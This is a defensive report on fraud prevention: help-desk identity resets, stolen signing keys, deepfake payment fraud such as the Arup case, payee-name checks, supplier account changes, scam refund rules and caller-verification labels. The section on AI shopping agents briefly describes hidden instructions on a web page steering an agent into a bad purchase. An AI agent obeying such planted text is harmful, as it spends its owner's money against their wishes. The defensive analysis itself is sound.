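1. Each employee registers a spare passkey or hardware key on the first day. Anyone who loses a phone uses the spare and doesn't need the help desk.
2. An employee with no spare can call, but the agent can only open a request. The software immediately notifies the employee's existing devices and their manager, so a real employee who didn't call can object.
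3. The employee shows an identity document in person, at an office or to a manager nearby. If nobody is close enough, they go through an identity check that reads a passport chip and compares the result with the record from hiring.
4. Whoever checked the employee approves the request by logging in with their own passkey. A phone call or chat message from the manager doesn't count.
5. The system issues a code that works once, within an hour, and only to register a new passkey. It also ends all open sessions.
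6. For system administrators and people who release payments, a second person has to approve, and the new passkey can't perform sensitive tasks for 24 hours.

The procedure does not accept employee numbers, birth dates or managers' names as proof of identity, because an AI agent can easily gather them. It does not accept a recognized voice either. Google Cloud reports that attackers clone executives' voices from recorded speeches and earnings calls and use the clones on help desk calls.

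Google has also advised companies to verify callers by video, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use Vishing to Impersonate IT Staff, Steal MFA Tokens*. A video check would probably have stopped the Clorox caller, but it is a weak choice for a new procedure because software can now imitate a face in real time.

The procedure delays employees who are locked out. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has ten lockouts a month that the spare keys don't solve, and each wastes a working day. The company then loses 120 days a year, or $48,000 at $400 a day. Clorox's cleanup bill alone was about a thousand times higher, so the procedure pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.1 percentage points. A smaller company would lose less in a breach but would also have fewer lockouts.

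Some cases are harder than the average suggests, such as a night nurse who can't see patient records or a salesperson stranded abroad. A hospital can let a supervisor sign the nurse in to a limited account for one shift. The salesperson may have to wait, and the company should say so in advance, because impersonators will pose as traveling executives who urgently need an exception.

Attackers also still call employees while posing as the help desk, as BlackFile's callers did. *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026) describes a campaign reported in August that targeted more than 200 firms, some of which paid ransoms. A company that never resets anything during a call can tell its staff to hang up on anyone who offers to do so.

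### When the signing key itself is stolen

Theft of an issuer's key is rarer than a bad reset but much worse, because the thief can create valid credentials for anyone.

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began using a stolen Microsoft key to read other people's email. After a normal login, Microsoft's servers sign a token that identifies the user to the mail system. The stolen key let the hackers sign their own tokens, so they needed no password or passkey. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made the mail system accept it for organizations too. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years earlier. The U.S. Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated, found that the hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people.

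The forged tokens passed every check, so the victims saw no failed logins or warnings. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it collected detailed logs of mailbox access, then a paid extra, and had set an alert for unusual patterns. When the board reported in 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one that covered Google's websites. Someone then used that certificate to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public.

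An Iranian user exposed the attack on August 28 by asking on a Google help forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. Chrome detected the false certificate because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites use. Most other browsers showed a normal secure connection. Investigators later counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the certificate, nearly all in Iran.

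| | DigiNotar, 2011 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| False credentials began | July 10 (Google certificate) | May 15 (first known use) |
| Outsider noticed | August 28 | June 15 |
| Issuer blocked them | August 29 | June 27 |
| Total time | 50 days | 43 days |

In both cases an outsider noticed the problem first, and most of the delay came before then. DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate a day after learning of it, but that wasn't enough, because many browsers accept a certificate when they can't reach the revocation service, and an attacker who controls the connection can block access to that service. DigiNotar's records were also incomplete, so nobody could list every false certificate.

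Browser makers therefore removed DigiNotar's root, which invalidated its genuine certificates too. The Dutch government used many of them and asked Microsoft to delay the update in the Netherlands while it found replacements. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

Certificate transparency has since made this kind of attack much easier to detect. Certificate authorities enter new website certificates in public logs, similar to the key logs that messaging apps use, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. A domain owner who monitors the logs can spot a false certificate within hours or days. Halden could monitor them for certificates in its own name and for lookalikes such as haldentirnber.example.

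Certificate Transparency logs cover public website certificates, not a company's private PKI or login tokens, so they would not have exposed Microsoft's forged tokens. The best protection in those systems is to keep keys in hardware that can't release them, replace the keys on schedule, and compare the credentials in use with the issuer's records. A token that the login server has no record of signing is a clear sign of a stolen key, but detecting one requires logging both the tokens issued and the tokens used, then comparing the two.

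## Confirming a payment request

In January 2024, criminals took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup without needing a stolen key or forged credential, because an employee in Hong Kong made every transfer himself. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the fraud hadn't compromised any of Arup's internal systems.

The fraud began in mid-January with a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first, but dropped his doubts after joining a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers, averaging $1.7 million each, to five bank accounts, all of them in Hong Kong according to Dezeen. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain.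 Police received a report on January 29, by which time the money was gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

| What happened | What might have stopped it | When that would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| A message asked for a secret transaction | DMARC, the check on an email's visible sender | If the message came from a lookalike domain, a free webmail account or a chat app |
| Fake colleagues held a video meeting | A meeting that admits only people with a company login | If the employee accepted a link to a meeting outside the company's system |
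| The employee dropped his doubts | A call to the finance chief on the number in the company directory | If he obeyed the demand for secrecy |
| He made the first transfer | A second approver who hadn't been in the meeting | If the approver simply took his word for it |
| He made 14 more | A one-day hold on first payments to new accounts, with an alert to head office | If nobody read the alert |

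Requiring a second approver is the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on the deceived person becoming suspicious. A stronger bank login would not have helped, since the person logging in was authorized.

### Why a genuine payment can be fraud

A bank checks that a transfer order comes from its customer, but the customer decides who gets the money. So every check can pass while the money goes to a thief, as in the fake bank call to the bookkeeper.

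Victims in Britain lost £576.4 million to this authorized payment fraud in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. Losses reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses to unauthorized fraud, in which someone else uses the victim's account or card, fell 2% to £343.5 million in the same six months.

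UK Finance distinguishes between cases where a criminal poses as someone else to divert a payment or make up a reason for one, and cases where the victim pays the intended party, who turns out to be dishonest.

| Fraud | Kind | Losses, 2020 | Losses, 2025 | Returned to victims, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False invoice or changed account details | Diverted | £68.8m | £41.3m | 48% |
| Fake chief executive | Diverted | £4.8m | £5.6m | 20% |
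| Fake bank or police | Diverted | £90.9m | £55.5m | 80% |
| Other fake organizations | Diverted | £55.8m | £36.9m | 80% |
| Goods that never arrive | Dishonest payee | £51.1m | £118.1m | 78% |
| Investment | Dishonest payee | £109.4m | £221.5m | 48% |
| Romance | Dishonest payee | £17.8m | £39.2m | 67% |
| Advance fee | Dishonest payee | £22.2m | £58.4m | 60% |

Losses to diverted payments fell from £220 million to £139 million while voice cloning became cheap. This suggests that ordinary controls can work against impersonation, although criminals may also have moved to schemes that don't require imitating a specific person. A single large fraud can also sharply raise the total in a small category. Arup's loss of about £20 million was more than three times what British victims of fake chief executives reported losing in all of 2025.

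### What strong authentication changed in Europe

Since 2019, EU law has required strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. Customers must provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval also covers the exact amount and payee, so it becomes invalid if a criminal changes either one in transit.

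The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that these checks remain effective against the kinds of fraud lawmakers had in mind, especially on cards. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) notes that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where shops often don't have to ask for strong authentication. Part of that gap probably reflects other risks of buying from abroad.

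Criminals have responded by manipulating payers. Total payment fraud in the area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Losses on bank transfers grew 24% to €2.5 billion, while card losses grew 4% to €1.3 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Transfers have one of the lowest fraud rates of any payment type, but a single transfer can be very large, as Payment Expert (2025) points out. The data start in 2022, after the rules took effect, so they can't show how much fraud there would have been without the rules.

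British figures go back further and show a similar split. Criminals who broke into customers' online, mobile and telephone banking stole £199.5 million in 2021 and £104.4 million in 2025. One-time codes for card purchases have worked less well, because criminals talk customers into revealing them. Remote card fraud cases reached a record 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132 in about a decade, a drop that UK Finance attributes partly to the codes.

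### Checking the name on the account

Banks traditionally routed transfers by account number and ignored the name that the payer typed. A criminal could therefore write "Halden Timber" on an invoice above anyone's account number. Payee-name checks close that gap:

1. The payer types in the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with its records and answers that it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that it can't tell. For a near match, it normally supplies the correct name.
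4. The payer sees the answer before approving the payment, and can go ahead regardless.

Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, became mandatory for the six largest banking groups in 2020. It now covers more than 99% of the firms that use Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, by a member of the team that built the service, reports a 59% fall in the rate of claims about payments to the wrong account and cites a 20–40% fall in losses from some types of fraud.

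The 59% mostly concerns honest mistakes. Invoice fraud is a better test, and cases fell from 4,721 in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025. Banks also added warnings and other controls in those years, so the check can't account for the whole decline. Bank of Ireland introduced the check 14 months late, leaving 1.14 million new payees and £6.9 billion in payments unprotected, and was fined £3.7 million (Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline*). Comparing fraud on those payments with fraud at banks that met the deadline would give a better estimate of the check's effect.

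The EU's version, Verification of Payee, started across the euro area on October 9, 2025, and consumers can't opt out (Deutsche Bank, *Verification of Payee*). By spring 2026, 2,768 payment firms had joined, all but 25 of them in the euro area (European Payments Council, 2026).

#### False alarms

Early checks produced many mismatches. In Luxembourg, 60% of checks gave a full match, 19% a near match and 14% no match, while 7% couldn't be completed, according to ABBL, the country's bankers' association. In France, about 80% of 180 million checks gave a full or partial match in the first month (Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*). Mismatches can occur when payers make typos, firms trade under names that differ from their legal ones, or couples share accounts. The payee's bank is liable for its answer, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee*, so it has a reason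 to be strict.

Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. At Luxembourg's 14% rate, 100,000 payments would produce 14,000 "no match" warnings, at most 10 of them for fraudulent payments. People who learn that the warning usually means a typo will start to ignore it. After the European check had been running for a year, IT Finanzmagazin's *Ein Jahr Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking* (2026) asked whether it was more of a burden than a protection.

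The warnings change some people's minds. One Australian bank counted more than 450,000 payments that customers abandoned after a "no match", according to Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). That total includes an unknown number of payments that customers abandoned to correct a typo. Firms can reduce false alarms by making the name on every invoice exactly match the name on their bank account.

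#### Accounts that pass

A criminal can often arrange for the name to match. Many use money mules, people who let criminals pass stolen money through their accounts. The criminal writes "please pay our finance partner, D. Keller" on the fake invoice, and the bank correctly confirms that the account belongs to D. Keller. A criminal can also register a company called Halden Timber Supplies and open a real account for it. In other scams, the caller persuades the victim to open an account in the victim's own name, often at a cryptocurrency exchange, then empties it.

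Some business payments go through without anyone seeing that the check of the payee's name was inconclusive. When a firm uploads a file of euro payments to Convera, a payments company, payments proceed automatically if the name is a near match or can't be checked, according to Convera's *Verification of Payee*. A criminal would only need an account with a name close to the supplier's.

PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports that the checks also tend to work only within one country, because each country builds its own. British victims sent £69.6 million abroad in authorized fraud in 2025, 40% more than in 2024. American plans for such checks were still taking shape in October 2026. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, drew attention to extra checks banks can make when a supplier's account changes,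 including checking the name on the new account (PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026)).

### Changing a supplier's bank details

A company that pays many invoices needs a procedure that works even when the request looks perfect, for example because it comes from the supplier's hijacked mailbox. Four rules do most of the work:

- **Fixed records.** The company stores each supplier's account and phone number when the contract begins, and pays only the stored account, whatever an invoice says.
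- **A known channel.** Somebody confirms each change by calling the stored number.
- **Two approvers.** Neither of them may be the person who entered the change, and each uses their own login.
- **A delay.** The first payment to a new account waits a day if it exceeds a set amount.

Suppose Halden Timber owes a sawmill, Pell Ridge, $84,600, due on Friday. At 10:05 a.m. on Tuesday, an email from the sawmill's real address asks Halden to pay into a new account.

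1. At 10:20 the bookkeeper enters the request as a proposed change. The record keeps the old account, and the system holds all payments to the sawmill.
2. At 10:45 the office manager calls the owner of the sawmill on the number in the original contract and gets voicemail. The manager decides to try again later and not to rely on a returned call, which could come from anyone.
3. At 2:10 p.m. the owner answers. The manager asks the owner to read out the new account number, because a busy person might say yes to a number that somebody else reads out.

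If the owner knows nothing about a new account, Halden cancels the change, warns the sawmill that someone may be reading its mail, and pays the old account on Friday. Dealing with the attempt has taken Halden's staff perhaps half an hour.

If the owner reads out the same number as the one in the email, the process continues:

4. At 2:25 Halden's bank checks the name on the account, if it offers that service, and reports a match.
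5. At 3:00 two directors approve the change, each with their own passkey. The system notifies every contact on the sawmill's record.
6. The payment exceeds Halden's $10,000 threshold, so the system holds it for 24 hours. It releases the $84,600 at 3:00 p.m. on Wednesday, two days before the deadline.

The threshold should apply to the total that a new account receives in its first month, since a criminal who knows the limit could otherwise split the payment into smaller ones. It also needs to be low enough to catch a typical fraud. British businesses lost £28 million in 1,217 cases of invoice fraud in 2025, an average of about £23,000 per case.

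A criminal can get around the callback in two stages, by getting Halden to update the sawmill's phone number in March and its bank account in May. Halden should therefore confirm a new phone number as strictly as a new account, by calling the old number. The procedure doesn't help if the sawmill's owner is dishonest, or if the fraudster is a newly added supplier. Halden needs to check new suppliers against company registers and confirm that someone on its staff remembers placing the order.

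Senior managers are the most likely to break the rules, because staff find it hard to refuse them. At Arup, the order appeared to come from the finance chief, so a procedure that let the finance chief waive the second approval would have failed.

### When an AI agent does the buying

Some people now let an AI agent shop for them. The shop receives the order and payment details from software, and can't tell whether the owner wanted the purchase. A signed mandate records what the owner allowed, in a form the shop can check. Google published a design that uses such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025.

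Designs differ, but a purchase would go roughly like this. Suppose the builder asks an agent to buy deck screws:

1. The builder sets the limits: deck screws, at most $200, from any of three named shops, before Friday. The app writes these into a mandate, along with a serial number and the agent's public key.
2. The builder approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the mandate.
3. The agent chooses a shop, which sends back a signed offer of 20 boxes for $184.
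4. The agent signs the offer with its own private key and returns it with the mandate.
5. The shop checks the builder's signature and the agent's, then checks that the item, price, shop and date are within the limits.
6. The builder's bank or card company looks up the serial number and records that the agent has spent $184.

Without the last step, the agent could present the same mandate to all three shops and spend $552, since each shop would see a valid signature and a $200 limit. The bank or card company also has to vouch that the signing key belongs to the builder.

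A mandate shows what the builder allowed, but not whether the agent chose well. A web page could contain hidden instructions that steer the agent toward worthless screws at $199. The builder can make this harder by naming the shops in advance. Signing the final order is safest, but the builder then has to be available when the agent is ready to buy.

Liability is less settled than the cryptography. Suppose the agent misreads the request and buys $184 of drywall screws, which the shop's software accepts as "screws". The builder didn't want them, the shop relied on a genuine signature, and the bank followed its instructions. Under payment law, liability generally depends on whether the customer authorized the payment, and it isn't clear whether signing a set of limits authorizes every purchase that arguably falls within them. Rules on repaying fraud victims are also hard to apply, because they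 protect people whom criminals deceive, and a criminal who defrauds an agent may have deceived only the software. For now, the card company's refund rules and the agent's terms of service will probably decide most disputes. A buyer can cap the possible loss by giving the agent a card with a low spending limit.

### Who repays the victim

Since October 7, 2024, British payment firms have had to repay most people tricked by criminals into making a domestic transfer. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the regulator planned a £415,000 limit but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The rule does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency, and firms can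 refuse to repay customers who were particularly careless.

The receiving bank's half matters most for incentives. A bank that held a mule's account used to have little to lose when stolen money arrived, because the victim was usually another bank's customer. It now has a financial reason to look for mules among its own customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023. That is £73 million a year, compared with extra costs to payment firms of £44–56 million. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most. Frontier takes this as a sign that the rule worked, although unusually high fraud figures also tend to fall by themselves. The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no comparison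 group.

UK Finance's rising totals seem to contradict that finding. Frontier explains that it counts scams when they happen, while UK Finance counts claims when banks close them, which can be years later for investment fraud. This difference in timing accounts for much of the 2025 increase. It is a less convincing explanation for the first half of 2026, when cases rose 25% and about 69% of them were purchase scams, which victims usually notice within weeks. The gains of the first year may be fading, or criminals may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover.

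The share of money that victims get back depends on which losses are counted. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms repaid 88% of the money in eligible claims over the first 18 months. Frontier's figure is lower, at 65%, because it includes losses the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It was 54% before the rule. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record claims differently.

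Banks worried that a guarantee would make customers careless. But only 24% of consumers know about the guarantee, and it can't make the rest careless. Firms have also rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, though this is weaker evidence because the rate depends on how firms judge claims as well as how customers behave.

British banks complain that they pay for fraud that begins elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms and 16% through phone companies, and UK Finance wants both industries to contribute. The argument for charging the receiving bank also applies to a platform that sells a fraudster an ad, though the banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that platforms that leave up scam content after a warning should compensate banks. The British Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned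 to consult on changes to its own rule in December 2026.

American law gives victims much less. Banks generally have to refund consumers when a thief makes the transfer, but not when the consumer does. A bank receiving a business transfer can usually rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name doesn't match. If Halden had sent its $84,600 to the fraudster's account, it would probably have had to bear the loss itself, so its main protection is the afternoon phone call to the sawmill.

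## Acting on a verified or unverified result

Halden's office manager calls the sawmill to confirm every change of account, even if the email passed all its checks. Most calls and messages don't justify that much work. The recipient sees a check mark, a verified name, a warning or, most often, nothing, and has to decide how far to trust the call or message.

### What a mark is worth

Suppose a phone company's customers receive 1,000 genuine calls and 100 fraudulent ones, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 10. A mark appears on 55% of the genuine calls and 10% of the fraudulent ones.

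- Among marked calls, 10 are fraudulent and 550 genuine, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 55.
- Among unmarked calls, 90 are fraudulent and 450 genuine, so the odds are 1 to 5.

The mark divides the odds of fraud by 5.5, and its absence doubles them. In general, let s be the share of genuine traffic that carries the mark and f the share of fraudulent traffic that does. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, a mark multiplies the odds of fraud by f/s, and a missing mark multiplies them by (1 − f)/(1 − s).

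If coverage of genuine calls rises to 95%, only 50 genuine calls lack the mark, compared with 90 fraudulent calls. The table shows how both effects grow with coverage if 10% of fraudulent calls still get a mark.

| Genuine calls with a mark | A mark divides the odds of fraud by | A missing mark multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 55% | 5.5 | 2 |
| 85% | 8.5 | 6 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 18 |
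| 99% | 9.9 | 90 |

When the share of genuine messages that carry the mark rises from 55% to 95%, the mark becomes less than twice as informative, but its absence becomes nine times as informative. In a partly deployed system, a mark can therefore be good evidence that a message is genuine long before a missing mark is good evidence that it is fake.

Coverage also varies by sender. With f at 10%, a missing signature would raise the odds sixfold on a call between two of the largest American carriers, where coverage is about 85%, but hardly at all on a call between two smaller ones, where TNS (2026) now puts coverage at around 20%. The person answering usually doesn't know which carrier the caller uses, but the phone company can often find out.

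A single organization can reach full coverage long before a country does. If every call from a bank's staff shows up in the bank's app, a call that doesn't is almost certainly fake. A domain owner who publishes p=reject in effect announces that nearly all its real mail will pass. Call signing seems to have no common equivalent to this policy, so the builder's phone company can't look up whether Halden's calls should always arrive signed.

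### American calls in August 2026

TransNexus publishes the share of robocalls at each attestation level, which shows how much the grades are worth in practice.

| Calls in August 2026 | Share that were robocalls | Odds of a robocall |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 3.2% | 1 to 30 |
| Grade A | 1.6% | 1 to 61 |
| Grade B | 3.8% | 1 to 25 |
| Grade C | 7.8% | 1 to 12 |

A call with an A is about half as likely to be a robocall as the average call. The effect was about the same in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from May 2026* (2026), where 1.8% of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 3.4% of all calls. If the August total includes unsigned calls, about 17% of robocalls had an A, compared with 34% of other calls. About 3.5% of calls without a grade would then be robocalls, which is close to the average, so a C would be a worse sign than no grade.

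These figures don't measure impersonation, because robocalls include a pharmacy's automated reminders but not live calls from a criminal using a cloned voice. They also cover only calls to one vendor's customers. TransNexus recommends using signers' records to identify robocalls, and if its own software does this, the comparison is partly circular.

Halving the odds of fraud helps somewhat in deciding whether to answer an unknown number, but very little in deciding whether to do what the caller asks. Suppose nine in ten callers who ask people to move their savings to a "safe account" are criminals, which is a low estimate because real banks don't ask for this. An A would lower the odds of fraud from 9 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, leaving about an 82% chance that the caller is a criminal.

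### Whether people notice and obey

Browser makers tried identity marks before phone companies did. For years, browsers showed a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had an extended validation certificate, which an issuer grants only after checking that the company legally exists. Customers were supposed to notice when a fake bank site lacked the bank's name.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this idea on users of Google's Chrome browser. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of browsers in each group. The two groups behaved almost identically. Both submitted forms on 43.5% of visits to these sites, and people accepted 55.9% of offers to fill in a saved credit card without the name, against 55.5% with it. People shown the name were more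 likely to click it to open an information panel, but they rarely did anything there. The experiment simulated a fake site that looks right in every other respect, so the name might still help someone who has already noticed an odd address.

The researchers also showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at an address that belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the site, 85% said it was Google. Six new address bar designs, meant to draw attention to the real domain, made people no more uncomfortable about logging in than the existing design did.

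Thompson and colleagues recommended interrupting people when a site's identity looks suspicious, for example with a full-page warning, rather than reassuring them when everything is normal. Their slides compare a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary "engine OK" light, and show Chrome's "Secure" label shrinking to a padlock and eventually disappearing. Chrome has since moved the company name out of the address bar and replaced the padlock with a neutral icon, and it labels unencrypted pages "Not secure". Warning about unencrypted pages is only practical because nearly all genuine sites now use encryption, so the warning seldom appears on one of them.

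Labels on phone calls seem to have more effect, perhaps because people have only a few seconds and little else to look at. In *Are You Going to Answer That?*, Sherman, Bowers and colleagues (2020) showed 34 people aged 20 to 32 mock calls with every combination of caller and screen design, six times each. In *I used to live in Florida*, Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues (2024) sent 27 people 36 mock calls each over two weeks, half of them from saved contacts. The table shows the share of calls participants answered.

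| What the screen showed | Unknown numbers (Sherman and colleagues) | Saved contacts (Sherman and colleagues) | All calls (Munyaka and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 35% | 100% | 24% |
| "Authenticated" or "verified" | 42% | 100% | 40% |
| Spam warning without the caller's name | 3% | 34% | 9–13% |
| Spam warning with the caller's name | 5% | 65% | Not tested |

The rise from 35% to 42% is uncertain because Sherman and colleagues call it statistically significant in their text but not in their table. The effect of the warnings on unknown numbers is much larger.

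Warnings work worst when the call seems to come from someone the person knows, as it does when a scammer poses as a relative. In Sherman and colleagues' earlier focus groups, nine of the 17 people who noticed a spam warning on a call from "Mom" said they would answer anyway. One explained, "I'll always take her call." In the main experiment, people also answered more of the flagged calls from saved contacts as the session went on, since nothing bad happened when they did.

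The two warnings in that experiment differed in color and layout as well as in whether they showed the name. Munyaka and colleagues tested the effect of the name alone in a survey of 143 people. Adding it to an otherwise identical "Spam" screen raised the share who said they would answer from 9% to 25%. Phone companies should therefore leave the name off a flagged call, especially if they suspect the number is spoofed.

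Half of the "Potential Spam" warnings in the two-week study were wrong, and participants learned this after each call they reacted to, but the false alarms didn't detectably change how they answered calls. With 27 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change. In the survey, 26% of the 31 participants with impaired vision said they would answer a call labeled "Spam", compared with 4% of sighted participants. Many blind people hear these labels through a screen reader, so designers need to test the spoken version too.

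Warnings can also make items without them seem safer. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which putting warnings on some items made people believe the others more, even after the researchers explained the labeling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes another study, in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

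Warnings about email senders probably lead to the same mistake. Gmail puts a question mark beside a sender it can't authenticate, and a reader could take no question mark as approval. But mail from a lookalike domain such as haldentirnber.example passes authentication and gets no question mark.

### Showing, warning or blocking

A phone company could also block suspicious calls, which spares its customers the decision but sometimes makes them miss a genuine call. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how likely the calls are to be fraudulent and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

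Suppose one scam call in 1,000 succeeds and costs the victim $5,000, so the average scam call costs $5. Suppose a wrongly blocked call costs $2, mostly in wasted time. Blocking then pays off when the odds that a call is fraudulent are higher than 2 to 5. In the earlier example with 55% coverage, blocking every unmarked call would prevent $450 in fraud and cost $900 in wrongly blocked calls. At 95% coverage, it would prevent the same $450 and cost $100.

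American call signing does not yet meet that threshold. By the August figures, out of every 10,000 calls, a company that blocked every call with a C would stop about 62 robocalls and 738 other calls. Blocking every call without an A would stop about 266 robocalls and more than 6,300 other calls. Verizon says it doesn't block calls on signature data alone.

The $2 average also obscures some much more serious mistakes. A blocked call from a hospital with a test result may matter more than hundreds of blocked delivery calls, and the patient may never learn that the hospital called. Existing FCC rules require phone companies to make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from government emergency numbers, and forbid them to block a call to 911 unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful. There seem to be no good public figures on how often companies block genuine calls.

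In the lab, warnings cut the number of calls people answered from unknown numbers by about 90%. A false warning therefore hurts an honest stranger almost as much as blocking the call would, although the stranger can usually still leave a voicemail.

Phone companies can avoid many of these mistakes by separating calls that fail a check from calls that nobody could check. Pothapala and colleagues do this in their design by including a separate "cannot tell" result.

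| Result | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts the caller | The call shows a bank helpline that never makes calls, or the bank's app shows no call | The phone company blocks the call, or the customer hangs up |
| There is no evidence either way | An old link removed the signature | The phone company puts the call through without a mark, and the customer judges the request |
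| The mark is valid | The call has an A | The customer can answer, but still confirms any request for money or codes through another channel |

As coverage rises, a regulator can move more calls and messages from the second row to the first, as Singapore did in stages with sender names on texts. Australia opened registration on November 30, 2025, and began over-stamping texts on July 1, 2026. The months in between gave honest senders time to register before their messages started to look suspicious.

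### Criminals who earn the mark

Some fraudsters can qualify for a mark instead of faking one. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who got an extended validation certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", a name that browsers then displayed next to the web address. Another researcher incorporated a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the well-known payments firm of that name and also got a valid certificate. In both cases, the issuer had checked a legally registered company with genuine documents.

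Phone fraudsters do the same on a larger scale. The Industry Traceback Group, which the FCC has designated to trace suspected illegal calls, found that the phone company where the call began had signed it in 65% of its 2025 cases, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Some of these signatures were improper. About 75 cases involved a spoofed number with an A, and in about 45 a spoofed call with an A came from a hacked calling platform. Impostors had also entered stolen company identities in the FCC's database of phone companies. But many of the other signatures may have been correct, since a scammer can rent a number.

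As more people trust a mark, criminals have more reason to get it, so f rises. Email shows where this can lead. If Darktrace's 70% DMARC pass rate for phishing emails is comparable with Cloudflare's 89% for all mail, a pass lowers the odds of fraud by only about a fifth. A failure raises them almost threefold, but fewer than a third of the phishing emails fail.

The label's wording should therefore match what somebody checked. Xfinity Mobile explains accurately that a verified call comes from the number on the screen, but customers can read more into "verified". *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes an earlier test in which a "Verified Number" label helped people decide to trust a call but not judge the caller's intentions. In Munyaka and colleagues' study, one man answered a verified call that he suspected was spam because it came from Florida, where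 he used to live.

A valid signature is still useful against registered fraudsters because it identifies the company that vouched for the call. A phone company can keep a record of each signer and give less weight to its grades if they prove unreliable. In August, 69% of the C-grade calls from the ten signers with the highest robocall rates were robocalls, against 7.8% of C-grade calls overall. For these calls, the signer is a far better guide than the grade. The gap is partly due to TransNexus choosing the ten by their results for that month, so a phone company should test such a rule on later calls.

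Fraudsters can respond by starting again under a new name. The Industry Traceback Group encounters at least 30 phone companies a month that it hadn't seen before. A new signer should start with little trust, for example with a limit on how many of its calls per day get a favorable label. This would slow honest start-ups for a few weeks but make each new identity less useful to a criminal.

### Counting losses, not blocked calls

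Companies and regulators often report how many calls or messages they have blocked. That number is a poor measure of success because it also rises when criminals send more. A fall in scams on one channel can be misleading too, because criminals may have moved to another.

Robocalls in the United States fell 8% in the first half of 2022, to 34.9 billion, but TNS (2022) reported that scammers were adding texts to evade detection. In Singapore, text scams fell while the total number of scams kept rising until 2025. In the Industry Traceback Group's cases, the share of calls that seemed to come from abroad dropped from about half in 2020 to under 10% in 2025, although these figures rely on phone companies' statements about their own location.

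In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026), Rupy, a lawyer who has worked on call tracing since 2014, told Congress that fraudsters quickly change routes when one stops working. His recent examples were SIM boxes and hacked office phone systems. He used this pattern to argue against rigid rules for phone companies, some of which might be his clients.

A defense can still be useful if criminals respond by moving to another route. The Industry Traceback Group believes that SIM boxes cost criminals more than their earlier methods, and higher costs should make some scams unprofitable. To find out whether they do, we need to know how much money people lose to scams in total.

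The best measure is losses per person across all channels, including calls, texts, email, social media and in-person meetings. Suppose that in a country of a million adults, yearly losses to phone scams fall from $40 million to $15 million after a new blocking rule, while losses through all other channels rise from $60 million to $82 million. The phone regulator could report a 63% drop, but the average adult's loss would have fallen only from $100 to $97.

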